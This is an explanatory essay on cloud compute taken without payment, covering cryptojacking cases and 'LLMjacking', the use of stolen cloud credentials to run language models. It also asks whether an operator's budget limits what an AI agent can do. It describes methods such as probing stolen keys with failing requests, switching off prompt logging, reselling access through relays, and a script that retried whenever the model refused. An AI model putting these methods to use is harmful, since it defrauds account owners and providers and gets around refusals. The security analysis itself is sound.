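# Stolen and unpaid computing power, and whether an AI agent is limited by its operator's budget

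## Who pays for an agent's computing, and where the limit sits

Unpaid computing power is processing capacity that one person uses while another person or company pays for it. Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour, and people have got hold of these machines by stealing passwords, opening accounts under false names, collecting free trials in bulk, or buying access from someone who had done so. For years they mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which means running a great deal of arithmetic in return for small amounts of digital money. Security researchers call this cryptojacking when the miner has no permission to use the machines. Since about 2024, people have also used them to run AI models.

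The second purpose bears on whether an AI agent is limited by its operator's budget. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions in several steps with little human input, and its operator is the person or organisation it runs for. Some operators give their agents broad freedom to act. OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger, lets a model such as Claude or ChatGPT act directly on its user's computer, read and send messages and order tickets. Fortune (2026) said the program's first weeks of fame showed how reckless agents can get. One reassuring reply is that a private person with a modest bank balance can't pay for much computing. Whether that limits the agent depends on who pays for the computing it uses, and when.

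### What an agent uses up

Operators buy compute, meaning processing capacity, in two main ways. They can rent whole machines by the hour and run a model on them, paying even when the machines are idle. Or they can send requests to a model that a provider already hosts. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and providers mostly charge for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

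Agents use far more tokens than chats do. An agent plans, searches files, runs a tool, reads the result, fixes a mistake and tries again, and each step sends the model the conversation so far. Providers reduce the cost by caching text that the model has already processed and charging a fraction of the input price to read it again.

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50 and an hour on Anthropic's agent service adds $0.08, for a total of $0.58, or about $0.43 if most of the input comes from the cache. At $0.58 an hour, $200 pays for roughly 345 hours.

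The rewrite of Bun is an example of a large job. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows running over 11 days, with 64 copies of the model at work in one phase. Sumner thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the token counts and an estimated cost of around $165,000 at API prices, which are the pay-as-you-go rates for programs that call a model directly. The table shows what the same tokens would cost at three sets of rates.

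| | Tokens | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 | $47,200 | $23,600 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 | $27,600 | $13,800 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $72,000 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Total | | $165,500 | $89,200 | $51,800 |

Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work, and the July column nearly matches Willison's estimate. Cheaper cached reads account for about three quarters of the fall in cost on the Fable models between July and November. The last two columns assume that the newer models would need the same number of tokens, which is a guess.

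Even at the Fable 5.2 price, the job would cost about $340 an hour, so an operator with $200 could run it for about 35 minutes. A small budget therefore does limit this kind of work, which uses a swarm of agents, though the same money would cover hundreds of hours of one agent doing light work in a code base. Sumner paid nothing because he works for Anthropic, and Willison counts the free tokens as a perk of the job.

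### Keys, identities and quotas

A provider checks a credential with each request, which may be a password, a key or a token that marks a logged-in session. For hosted models the usual credential is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The provider charges the key's owner no matter who sent the request, so anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money.

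Big cloud platforms also use identities, which are named accounts for people or programs inside a customer's main account, each with its own permissions. An identity with broad permissions can start new machines or switch on AI models, and the platform bills the customer for them. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the login-software company FusionAuth recommends replacing fixed API keys with credentials that expire quickly and give access only to the model the job needs.

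Providers also set quotas, which cap how fast or how much an account may use a service. Anthropic has three standard tiers of rate limits, from entry level to large production use, and its sales team arranges anything higher. A rate limit doesn't directly cap spending, so an account can stay within it all month and still owe far more than its owner expected.

The point at which money limits an agent depends on when the customer pays. If an operator buys $200 of credit in advance and can't go below zero, the agent stops when the credit runs out. Many business customers pay after use instead. When a customer uses Anthropic's own platform through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic reports the usage every hour, the invoice comes once a month, and there is no prepaid option. Until the invoice arrives, the customer's bank balance doesn't stop the agent, but the quota, a spending limit (if the customer has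 set one), or a person who notices can. A thief using the same account can also run up charges until then, which is how the bills from stolen AI access could reach $100,000 a day.

Stolen use can be hard to notice. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the cloud security company Sysdig, told IT Brew that a thief who uses few tokens may never be detected, while one who uses two billion a day may cause a visible spike. But the Bun job averaged about seven billion tokens a day, and a company that routinely ran jobs of that size could overlook an extra two billion.

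### The claim that budget limits reach

The claim at issue is that an agent can do only what its user can pay for, even if a reckless user gives it great freedom.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment". In their account, people commonly fear that growing capability will lead to growing power, and that growing power will lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to give up on stopping capability from leading to power, and try instead to make powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, but want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

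Resources play a limited part in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They borrow the rule of least privilege from computer security, under which nobody gets more than the "minimum resources needed for their tasks", but their examples of such resources are confidential information and tools. They name financial controls as one of institutions' existing layers of protection. In discussing policy, they list access to resources, along with autonomy and organisational ability, as something that would make an AI system more powerful. They do not argue in their treatment of power, risk and policy that an operator's budget caps what an agent can do, which is a further inference from their distinction.

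It is understandable to conclude that an agent is limited by its operator's budget. The safeguards in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mostly presuppose an organisation that tests a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, which takes the order so literally that it might try to steal them. Its owners, they say, would shut it down at once and redesign it. A hobbyist who gives an agent full access to a laptop has done no such testing and has no finance department, so the hobbyist's bank balance is about the only control left. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an inconspicuous deployer losing control of an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they treat this as a form of catastrophic misalignment, which they regard as speculative.

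The budget claim resembles one about permissions. WorkOS, which sells login and permission software, said that an agent carrying its user's own API key "can't reach past what the person can reach". Neither limit holds if the agent uses credentials other than its user's.

The claim therefore needs two premises besides the distinction between capability and power. The agent's compute has to come from an account that the operator pays for, and the operator has to pay close to the going rate. Even then, the budget limits how much computing the agent can use, but not how much damage it can do with each dollar of computing. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can delete every message in it for very little money.

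### The budget ratio

A simple measure shows how far the second premise holds in a given case. It has no established name; "budget ratio" will do.

budget ratio = list price of the compute used ÷ what the operator paid for it

If an operator pays $200 and uses $200 of compute at list price, the ratio of compute used to money paid is 1. If the same $200 brings in $2,000 of compute, the ratio is 10, and an estimate of the agent's compute based on the operator's budget would be too low by a factor of ten. The claim that an agent is limited by its operator's budget means that this ratio stays near 1.

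The list price has to be the one in force on the day of use. Google's published prices for two Gemini 4 models, as listed by Willison, double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens, so the same unpaid use would count for twice as much in December as in November. The list price also has to match the mode of service. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that can wait, and an operator who pays the half price for such work still has a ratio of 1. A negotiated volume discount is legal but does push the ratio a little above 1.

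When the operator pays nothing, the ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero. In those cases, only the compute's list price and what ended its use are worth reporting.

### Four ways to push the ratio above 1

The most direct way to steal computing power is to obtain a company's API key or cloud credentials and run models at that company's expense. Sysdig calls this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), and says it coined the term in May 2024. The term also covers the use of models on a victim's own server, in which case the victim loses electricity and capacity instead of receiving a provider's bill for tokens.

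An operator can also defraud a provider without involving other customers. The operator opens an account under a false identity or with a payment card that will fail when charged, uses the service on credit, and disappears before the invoice is due, leaving the provider with nobody to collect from.

Overuse of free allowances involves smaller amounts per account. Anthropic, for example, gives each customer organisation 1,550 free hours of machine time a month for running code, worth $77.50 at its list price of $0.05 an hour. That is a trivial sum for one organisation, but it adds up when one person poses as several hundred.

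Finally, an operator can buy access from someone who has done one of these things. The buyer pays money, so the ratio is finite and one can calculate it from the reseller's price. The buyer may need no technical skill and may not know where the access came from. This makes purchase the most relevant of the four methods to an operator with little money and no technical skill.

The loss from computing with a given list price depends on who bears it. If someone steals a customer's key, the customer is billed at list price unless the provider forgives the charge. A provider tricked by a fake account loses only what it spent to supply the computing, which is less than list price. Figures for ordinary subscriptions show roughly how much less.

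### Subscriptions as a legal comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic sell flat-rate plans as well as metered access, and heavy users get much more from these plans than they pay for. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (May 2026) that he paid $200 for two subscriptions and used $2,180.16 of tokens at API prices over 30 days, a budget ratio of about 11. He considers himself only a moderately heavy user.

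The research firm SemiAnalysis bought one of each plan and ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits, according to its post in Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. According to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, a $200 ChatGPT Pro plan allowed about $14,000 of usage a month at API prices, and Anthropic's top plan, also $200, allowed about $8,000. A subscriber could therefore legally use computing priced at about 70 times the subscription fee on the first plan and 40 times on the second.

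Tom's Guide points out that API prices are retail prices, well above what the computing costs the companies. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI starts to lose money on its most expensive plan once use passes about 5.7 per cent of the allowance, and Anthropic at about 10 per cent. Both work out at roughly $800 of list-price use for a $200 fee. If that is right, a dollar of computing at list price costs the provider about 25 cents to supply, and a user who exhausts OpenAI's allowance, worth $14,000 at list price, costs the company something like $3,500. A provider's loss from a false account would also be roughly a quarter of the list price of the computing used.

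Agents can run on these plans. Anthropic announced a change to how its subscriptions cover the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, but paused it in June 2026. In November 2026, SDK use still drew on the ordinary subscription limits when the user signed in with a plan, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Large companies don't get this discount. Willison reports that enterprise customers of both firms were paying API prices by April 2026, and that Anthropic also charged them $20 per seat, which puts their ratio slightly below 1.

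So the second premise of the budget claim already fails for some private users who obey the law. In June 2026, a stolen-access scheme with a ratio of 20 would have been a worse deal for its customers than a fully used $200 plan. Still, a subscriber who wants more than the weekly cap allows has to pay for another plan. At July prices, the Bun job would have used up about twenty months of Anthropic's top plan at its limit. The subscriber's budget therefore sets a limit, though it goes forty times further than expected. With a stolen key, the limit is the victim's quota and how long the victim takes to notice, regardless of the operator's own money.

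## Cryptocurrency mining on cloud accounts nobody paid for

The mining cases are older than the AI ones. One ended in a criminal conviction, so its figures come from prosecutors. Most of the other figures come from companies that sell security software and have some interest in reporting large numbers. Even so, the cases give a fair idea of how much computing a person can get with little or no money, how quickly, and for how long.

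### How mining turns computing into money

In many cryptocurrencies, miners do the computation that validates new payments and receive new coins in return. Small miners usually join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and pays each miner a share of the reward.

Mining suits stolen machines well because the work splits into small pieces that need no coordination, so a miner who loses one machine loses only that machine's share. The miner also doesn't have to find customers. Miners usually choose Monero, which hides who has paid whom. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) also gives a practical reason for this choice. Mining on graphics processors (GPUs) would earn more, but most cloud machines don't have one, and Monero is the most valuable private coin that an ordinary processor can mine.

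Before the cloud cases, illicit miners mostly used malware on other people's computers. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, including 1.2 million malicious miners. They extracted wallet addresses from the mining malware, looked up what mining pools had paid to those addresses, and linked more than 4.4 per cent of all Monero to illicit mining. A few campaigns had earned millions of dollars.

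The earnings per machine were tiny, though. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) covers websites that mine on their visitors' computers while a page is open. One site had 87 million visits a month, averaging four and a half minutes each, and its estimated income from mining was $2,747 a month, or about 0.04 cents for each hour of a visitor's computer time. Anyone who wants a real income from mining needs very many machines, and a cloud account can supply hundreds in a few minutes.

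### Charles Parks and the 10,000 students

From about January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. These figures come from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025).

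Parks opened his own accounts rather than breaking into other people's. He used a variety of names and email addresses from companies he ran, including MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He then persuaded the providers to give him more than a new customer would normally get. He falsely told one of them that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously".

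The providers approved higher levels of service and let him defer payment, according to the prosecutors' earlier announcement, *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* (2024). He deflected their questions about his odd usage and growing unpaid balances. SecurityWeek, citing the indictment, reported that the extra service included GPUs and that he used tools to get the most out of the machines. He mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero.

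The prosecutors have not named the two companies. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* gives the indictment's descriptions, which fit Amazon and Microsoft: a Seattle company that lost $2.5 million and a Redmond company that lost more than $969,000. The Seattle company eventually removed the defendant for non-payment and suspected fraud, but he kept registering accounts, according to TechRadar's *Crypto miner arrested for skipping on millions in cloud server bills*.

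Parks mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing he took. This assumes he mined roughly $970,000, the figure given in CryptoPotato's *Cryptojacker Charged With Defrauding Two Cloud Providers of $3.5M*. That figure is suspiciously close to the loss DCD reports for the Redmond company, so CryptoPotato may have confused the two. It makes little difference, because mining $1 million would have returned 29 cents per dollar.

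Over the eight months, he used an average of more than $14,000 of computing a day. By April he had bought a Mercedes. The mining doesn't seem to have taken much work. In a YouTube video in September 2022, he said he had spent the first ten days of 2021 writing "a really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of the year.

The budget ratio is undefined here because the prosecutors describe computing that Parks did not pay for. He was limited by how much credit two companies would give a customer with a plausible story. Both had quotas, and he got them raised by asking. The Seattle company also closed his accounts, but this stopped him only under the names it already knew.

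The courts acted too late to limit his computing. According to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), also from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he was arrested on 13 April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes, leaving the amount of restitution to be decided later. The prospect of prison did not stop his mining in 2021, though it may well deter others.

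### PurpleUrchin and the free tiers

Parks needed large accounts and had to talk to the providers to get them. A group that security researchers call PurpleUrchin, or Automated Libra, instead collected a huge number of small free accounts.

Many of its accounts were with services that build and test software. A programmer uploads some code, and the service starts a machine, runs whatever commands the programmer specifies, and shuts the machine down. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, gave each free account 2,000 minutes of machine time a month, or about 33 hours. The commands are supposed to test the code, but they can also start a cryptocurrency miner. Sysdig calls mining on free accounts "freejacking".

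In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (October 2022), Crystal Morin of Sysdig counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on the application host Heroku and 900 on Buddy, another build service. Three months later, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported over 130,000 accounts across several services, including 100,723 on Heroku. Unit 42 had collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own data and traced its activity back to August 2019, which probably explains most of the difference.

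The group opened the accounts with software that operated an ordinary web browser, filled in the sign-up form, made each request appear to come from a different place, and read the confirmation email. The software also got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. In one of GitHub's puzzles, the user had to pick out a spiral galaxy, which the software did with very simple image analysis. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Other software started the miners, tracked earnings and traded the coins on exchanges.

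Each account earned almost nothing. Morin estimates that a free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that the group would need several thousand of them to earn $137, roughly the price of one Monero. The same computing would have cost a paying customer about $103,000. Dividing that by $15 gives nearly 6,900 accounts used for a month each, so each account would earn about two cents a month.

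Even that may be too generous. The group mostly mined obscure coins such as Tidecoin and Sugarchain, which were worth very little. Morin thinks it chose them partly because their mining software was harder to detect. She considers money the most probable motive, but also discusses whether the operation was a trial run for more valuable coins, a cover for something else, or preparation for an attack on one of the small currencies. Anyone who controls most of a currency's mining power can interfere with its payments.

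The Heroku accounts give a rough idea of the total. Morin estimates that a free account at the other services costs $7 to $10 a month. If each of the 100,723 Heroku accounts cost the same and used one month's allowance, together they used $700,000 to $1 million of computing. At the return she estimates for GitHub, that would have mined about $1,000 worth of coins. But nobody has published how long the accounts lasted, and many may have done little or no mining.

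Some providers had already slowed account creation with CAPTCHAs and similar checks, and some required a valid credit card even for free use. PurpleUrchin got around both defenses. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had used fake or possibly stolen cards, then abandoned the accounts when the bills arrived, a tactic Unit 42 calls "Play and Run". One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, though it suspected that others were much larger.

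Some of the group's GitHub projects disappeared while Sysdig was watching, and Sysdig couldn't tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the allowance. Losing an account hardly mattered to the group, which could replace one in well under a minute. A cap on each account limits a person's total use only if the provider can also limit how many accounts that person has. Companies that offer free use of AI models have since had the same problem with people pooling free accounts.

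### Mining on customers' accounts

Other miners take over a paying customer's cloud account. This gives them a larger quota from the start, and the account already has a working payment method.

They can use up that quota very quickly. In its annual threat report for 2024, Sysdig (2024) counted more than 500 new "cryptomining instances" every 20 seconds in one attack. An instance is a rented virtual machine. *Cloud Threats Deploying Crypto CDN* (Chierici, 2024) describes the attack, which had no real victim because the account was a decoy that Sysdig had set up to attract attackers. On 26 February 2024, someone broke in, requested machines in batches of 500 across several regions, and had almost 6,000 within minutes.

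These machines joined the Meson Network, which pays in its own tokens for storage and internet bandwidth, so they weren't mining in the usual sense either. The tokens did not yet have a market price. Sysdig had restricted the account to the smallest type of machine but still estimated the cost at more than $2,000 a day, plus up to $22,000 a month for internet addresses. Chierici is sure the attacker would have taken larger machines if the account had allowed them. The restriction therefore kept the daily cost down, but it didn't limit the number of machines.

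Estimates for other attacks are higher. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SCARLETEEL 2.0* gives a conservative estimate by Sysdig's researchers that a group called SCARLETEEL would have cost its victim over $4,000 a day if they hadn't stopped it. Another operation, AMBERSQUID, could cost victims more than $10,000 a day. Brucato (2024) explains in *AWS's Hidden Threat* that it spread its miners over several less familiar Amazon services. Putting them all on ordinary rented machines would have required Amazon's approval for a higher quota. The total cost of such attacks depends on how long it takes someone to notice them.

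AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a more recent campaign, which began on 2 November 2025. The attackers had stolen credentials with nearly full administrative powers over several customers' accounts. They first checked each account's quotas and whether they had permission to start machines. They had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

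The attackers set up 14 groups of machines, each starting with 20 and able to grow to 999. Together the groups could reach almost 14,000 machines in one account, far more than most quotas allow. When the groups had used up their share of the quota, the attackers started individual machines to take whatever was left. They also turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so the victims had to turn it off before they could shut anything down.

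Amazon's post also advertises GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, and omits the number of victims and their losses. But it is useful evidence about quotas, because Amazon can see what happened inside the accounts. The attackers tried to use the entire quota. An account with a high quota that its owner rarely needs is therefore worth more to a thief than one with a low quota.

Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* (2026) reports Google's finding that, in the incidents it observed on its cloud in the second half of 2025, unpatched third-party software had overtaken weak or missing credentials as the main point of entry. Attackers were installing miners within about 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

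### What a dollar of computing yields

Anna Belak of Sysdig writes in The Stack that criminals steal the servers and power needed for mining because these typically cost more than the coins are worth. The best-known estimate of how far the costs exceed the coins' value comes from Sysdig's study of TeamTNT, which attacked cloud systems from late 2019 and may have been one person.

Sysdig (2022) announced that TeamTNT had mined $8,100 of cryptocurrency and cost its victims $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined. Lang explains that Sysdig's researchers found ten TeamTNT wallets that had received about 40 Monero in total. They then tested the cost of mining one Monero on machines rented from Amazon, and got a median of about $11,000 across many types of machine.

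The $430,000 is an estimate of what the mining would have cost at Amazon's prices, not a total of actual bills. Some victims may have owned their servers and received no cloud bill at all. If Sysdig missed some wallets, the ratio of cost to earnings wouldn't change much, since extra coins would raise both. The ratio depends heavily on the price of Monero, which Sysdig took from around April 2022. At twice that price, the cost per dollar mined would have been about $27.

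| | Compute at list price | Coins mined | Coins per dollar of compute | Budget ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, 2021 | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | 28 cents | 3.6 |
| TeamTNT, estimate | $430,000 | $8,100 | 1.9 cents | 53 |
| Free GitHub accounts, estimate | $103,000 | $137 | 0.13 cents | 750 |

The last column follows from the budget ratio, *B*. An operator pays 1/*B* dollars for compute with a list price of one dollar. If that compute yields *r* dollars in coins, mining makes money only if *r* is more than 1/*B*, so *B* must be more than 1/*r*. To profit at Parks's rate of return, an operator would have to pay less than 28 per cent of the list price, and at TeamTNT's, less than 2 per cent.

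Ordinary discounts aren't large enough to make mining profitable, and a customer who pays list price loses money on every hour of it. Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking* says PurpleUrchin's mining wouldn't have been profitable if it had paid for the computing. When someone else pays, nearly all of the income is profit. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* calls this "a license to print money", but adds that attackers need a lot of machines before the small gains amount to much.

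The three returns differ so widely partly because Parks had GPUs, while the TeamTNT and GitHub estimates are for mining Monero on ordinary processors. Cloud prices also differ. Mining one Monero cost about $11,000 at Amazon's prices and $103,000 at GitHub's, presumably because GitHub charges for a convenient testing service and not just for a processor. Monero's price had also fallen by about a third between the two estimates. For these reasons, none of the three returns is a fixed rate for mining in general.

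### Using the compute directly

A miner turns computing into money and loses most of its value in the process. The $8,100 that TeamTNT made from mining would have bought, at list price, less than 2 per cent of the $430,000 worth of cloud computing it took. An operator who wants to run an AI agent needs the computing itself, so they could use stolen machines directly and avoid this loss.

A miner's income is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the miner controls. Sysdig's *Global Threat Year-in-Review* (2024) describes RUBYCARP, a group that had operated for at least ten years, and one member's wallet that took in a little over $22,800 in two years. At TeamTNT's rate of return, mining that much would take about $1.2 million of rented computing. The comparison is very rough, since coin prices had changed and RUBYCARP used whatever servers it could break into, but the computing would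 still have cost far more to rent than the wallet took in.

Much of this computing power would be useless for running a large AI model. The free GitHub machines had two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and the machines from the decoy account in the Meson case were even smaller. Mining works on thousands of weak machines that never communicate with each other, but a large model needs a lot of fast memory in one place, or in machines with very fast connections between them, and 130,000 free accounts don't provide that. They could run the simple software that controls an agent, but running the model costs more.

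In the Amazon campaign, however, some of the 14 groups requested machines with GPUs or chips made for machine learning, which companies rent to train and run AI models. With the same access, an operator could have installed a freely downloadable model and used it to run an agent until the customer or Amazon stopped the machines. Parks also had GPUs for months, but the models available to download in 2021 were far weaker than today's.

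Every extra machine earns miners a bit more, so they have a reason to take as many as they can, which makes them easier to catch. An operator with a particular job to do can take only what it needs and then stop. Sysdig also says that mining causes a recognisable rise in processor use, which sets off an alert at once, whereas a stolen call to a language model looks much like a legitimate one.

Some criminals still mine cryptocurrency, although Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking. In July 2026, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI gateways for mining. A gateway passes a company's requests on to AI models, in this case through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Mining still appeals to thieves because the coins are worth money to anyone, while stolen access to a model is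 worth something only to a person who has a use for it or can find a buyer.

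## The first documented theft of cloud accounts to run language models

In May 2024, Sysdig described the attack that gave LLMjacking its name. This seems to be the first published case, but Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that the security company had already seen someone misuse a client's account in the same way on 20 February 2024.

Unlike miners, the intruders wanted the models' output, or whatever other people would pay for it.

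### One unpatched website and ten AI services

The intruders got in through a website built with Laravel, a free toolkit for web applications. The site ran a version of Laravel with a security flaw that had been public since 2021, and its server held credentials for a cloud account. The intruders copied the credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude through the cloud provider.

Sysdig also found the script the attackers used to test credentials. It covered ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. The script sent requests that were bound to fail, and the type of error showed whether the account had access to a model. It also checked the account's quotas and, where possible, whether the account kept a record of prompts. Failed requests produce no text to charge for, so a customer who watched only the bill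 would probably not have noticed the test.

The evidence for resale is indirect, and a few friends sharing stolen keys would have left much the same traces. The script contained a reference to OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program for running a relay. A relay forwards its users' requests to a model using keys the users never see, so one person can let many others use stolen keys. Some requests to the stolen account also carried that program's signature. Sysdig concluded that the intruders meant to sell access, though it mentioned extracting the models' training data as another possible motive. It found a relay of this kind running on the open internet but had no evidence linking it to the attack.

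The attack may not have had a victim in the usual sense. Sysdig had turned on full recording of prompts "in our setup", which suggests that the account was a decoy like the one in the Meson case.

### Where $46,080 a day comes from

Sysdig warned that such an attack could cost its victim more than $46,000 a day. The figure is the product of a quota, a price, the minutes in a day and the number of regions, which are the separate groups of data centres where a cloud company offers its services:

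500,000 tokens a minute × $0.000016 a token × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

The quota was the initial limit for Claude 2 on Bedrock, counting input and output together. Claude 2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens, and Sysdig used the midpoint, $16. At the full quota, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day in one region. Bedrock was available in seven regions at the time, but not every region had every model, which may be why Sysdig multiplied the daily figure by four.

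Sysdig presents this hypothetical bill as a worst case, in which the thief uses the full quota in four regions around the clock and nobody steps in. Using the full quota would also lock the company out of its own models, which its staff would probably notice before they saw an invoice.

The result also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. Chats and agents usually use much more input than output. At nine input tokens per output token, the same quota would cost $27,648 a day. It would cost $69,120 if every token were output, which is impossible in practice. Sysdig's figure is therefore a fair guide to the scale of the possible loss but not a strict maximum.

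### Switching on models the customer never used

Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before they could use it. In the May case, the intruders looked for models the customer had already enabled. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that intruders were now enabling models themselves, which Permiso also saw. For some models, intruders had to fill in a form with the company's name, its website and a reason for wanting access. One intruder often gave the address of an unrelated Brazilian website.

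This made many more accounts worth stealing. Intruders could now run up an AI bill for a company that had never used AI, provided the stolen credentials had broad enough permissions. Some also turned off prompt logging, whereas earlier intruders had only avoided accounts that had it on.

Sysdig raised its estimate of the possible loss to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model. It didn't publish the calculation, but the model's price alone roughly accounts for the increase. Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, with a midpoint of $45. Using that midpoint in the May formula, with the same quota and regions, gives $129,600 a day.

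Sysdig also reported that requests rose tenfold during July 2024 and that the number of internet addresses taking part doubled over the first half of the year. The rise in requests is weak evidence of a general trend because two bursts made up nearly 90 per cent of the traffic. Sysdig had been seeing a few hundred requests a day. Of the just over 85,000 requests it counted in total, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 came on 24 July. A single relay operator loading a stolen key could have caused either burst.

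### What people did with the stolen models

About 95 per cent of the content that Sysdig recorded was role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character, and much of it was sexual. Sysdig examined the language of about 4,800 prompts and found that 80 per cent were in English and 10 per cent in Korean. One user sent the model a picture of a puzzle to get a perfect score.

Another user was a student at a Russian university who used Claude through stolen Amazon credentials. The student's degree project was a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig believes the student went through a bot hosted abroad. Sysdig also says that sellers of stolen access served people whom AI companies had banned. These users couldn't have bought access directly from the companies that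 restricted or banned them, whatever their budget.

None of the recorded uses was an agent in the full sense. The closest was a script that one user had a model write. It ran a fixed loop, sending requests to Claude 3 Opus several at a time, saving the answers and trying again when the model refused. But the stolen access would have been enough to run an agent. When Amazon introduced a new way to call models that let them use outside software tools, intruders were using it within 30 days, though Sysdig doesn't mention anyone using the tools.

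These records probably over-represent careless users. Sysdig could read only the prompts of people who hadn't checked whether the account was recording them, and OAI Reverse Proxy by default doesn't use an Amazon key when recording is on. Someone running an agent to commit a crime would have more reason to check than someone chatting with an imaginary companion. The role-play figure is therefore weak evidence of what happened in accounts that kept no record.

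### The $30,000 burst

In October 2024, Sysdig announced that an attack had left a victim "on the hook" for $30,000 in three hours, the best-known loss from this period. MSSP Alert's *Sysdig* (2024) repeated the figure as money the victim owed.

The underlying report, Sysdig's *2024 Global Threat Year-in-Review*, is less definite. It describes 80,000 calls to a model in three hours in July, which "equates to" a bill of roughly $24,000 to $30,000. The researchers counted the calls but estimated the cost. The September account gives 61,000 calls in three hours, apparently for the same burst, and Sysdig doesn't explain the difference.

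The estimate is also higher than Sysdig's own maximum allows. At $129,600 a day, three hours at full quota would cost $16,200. For the cost to reach $24,000 or more, the account must have had a higher quota than the formula assumes, used more regions, or produced an unusual amount of output. Otherwise, the estimated cost per call of 30 to 38 cents is too high.

This can be compared with an actual bill. Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own Amazon keys on GitHub in June 2024 and recorded what people did with it. In August, a role-playing service that Permiso couldn't identify for certain used the key heavily over two days. Krebs on Security (2024), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, billed Permiso $3,500 for those two days. Most of that was for about 75,000 calls, at a little under 5 cents each.

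In the attacks Permiso studied, thieves mostly used Claude 3 Sonnet, which cost a fifth as much per token as Opus. If the calls in Sysdig's burst were about as long as those in Permiso's test, the cost would have been:

| Calls in three hours | If all went to Claude 3 Sonnet | If all went to Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 61,000 (September account) | about $2,800 | about $14,000 |
| 80,000 (October report) | about $3,700 | about $19,000 |

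Sysdig doesn't say which model the burst used. A cost of $14,000 would be below the three-hour maximum.

### How much support there is from outside Sysdig

Sysdig sells cloud security, and in its May post it recommends its own product for detecting the attack. Some of the apparent confirmation also relies on Sysdig's research. Wiz, another security company, lists the Laravel case in its threat database, but its entry restates Sysdig's account.

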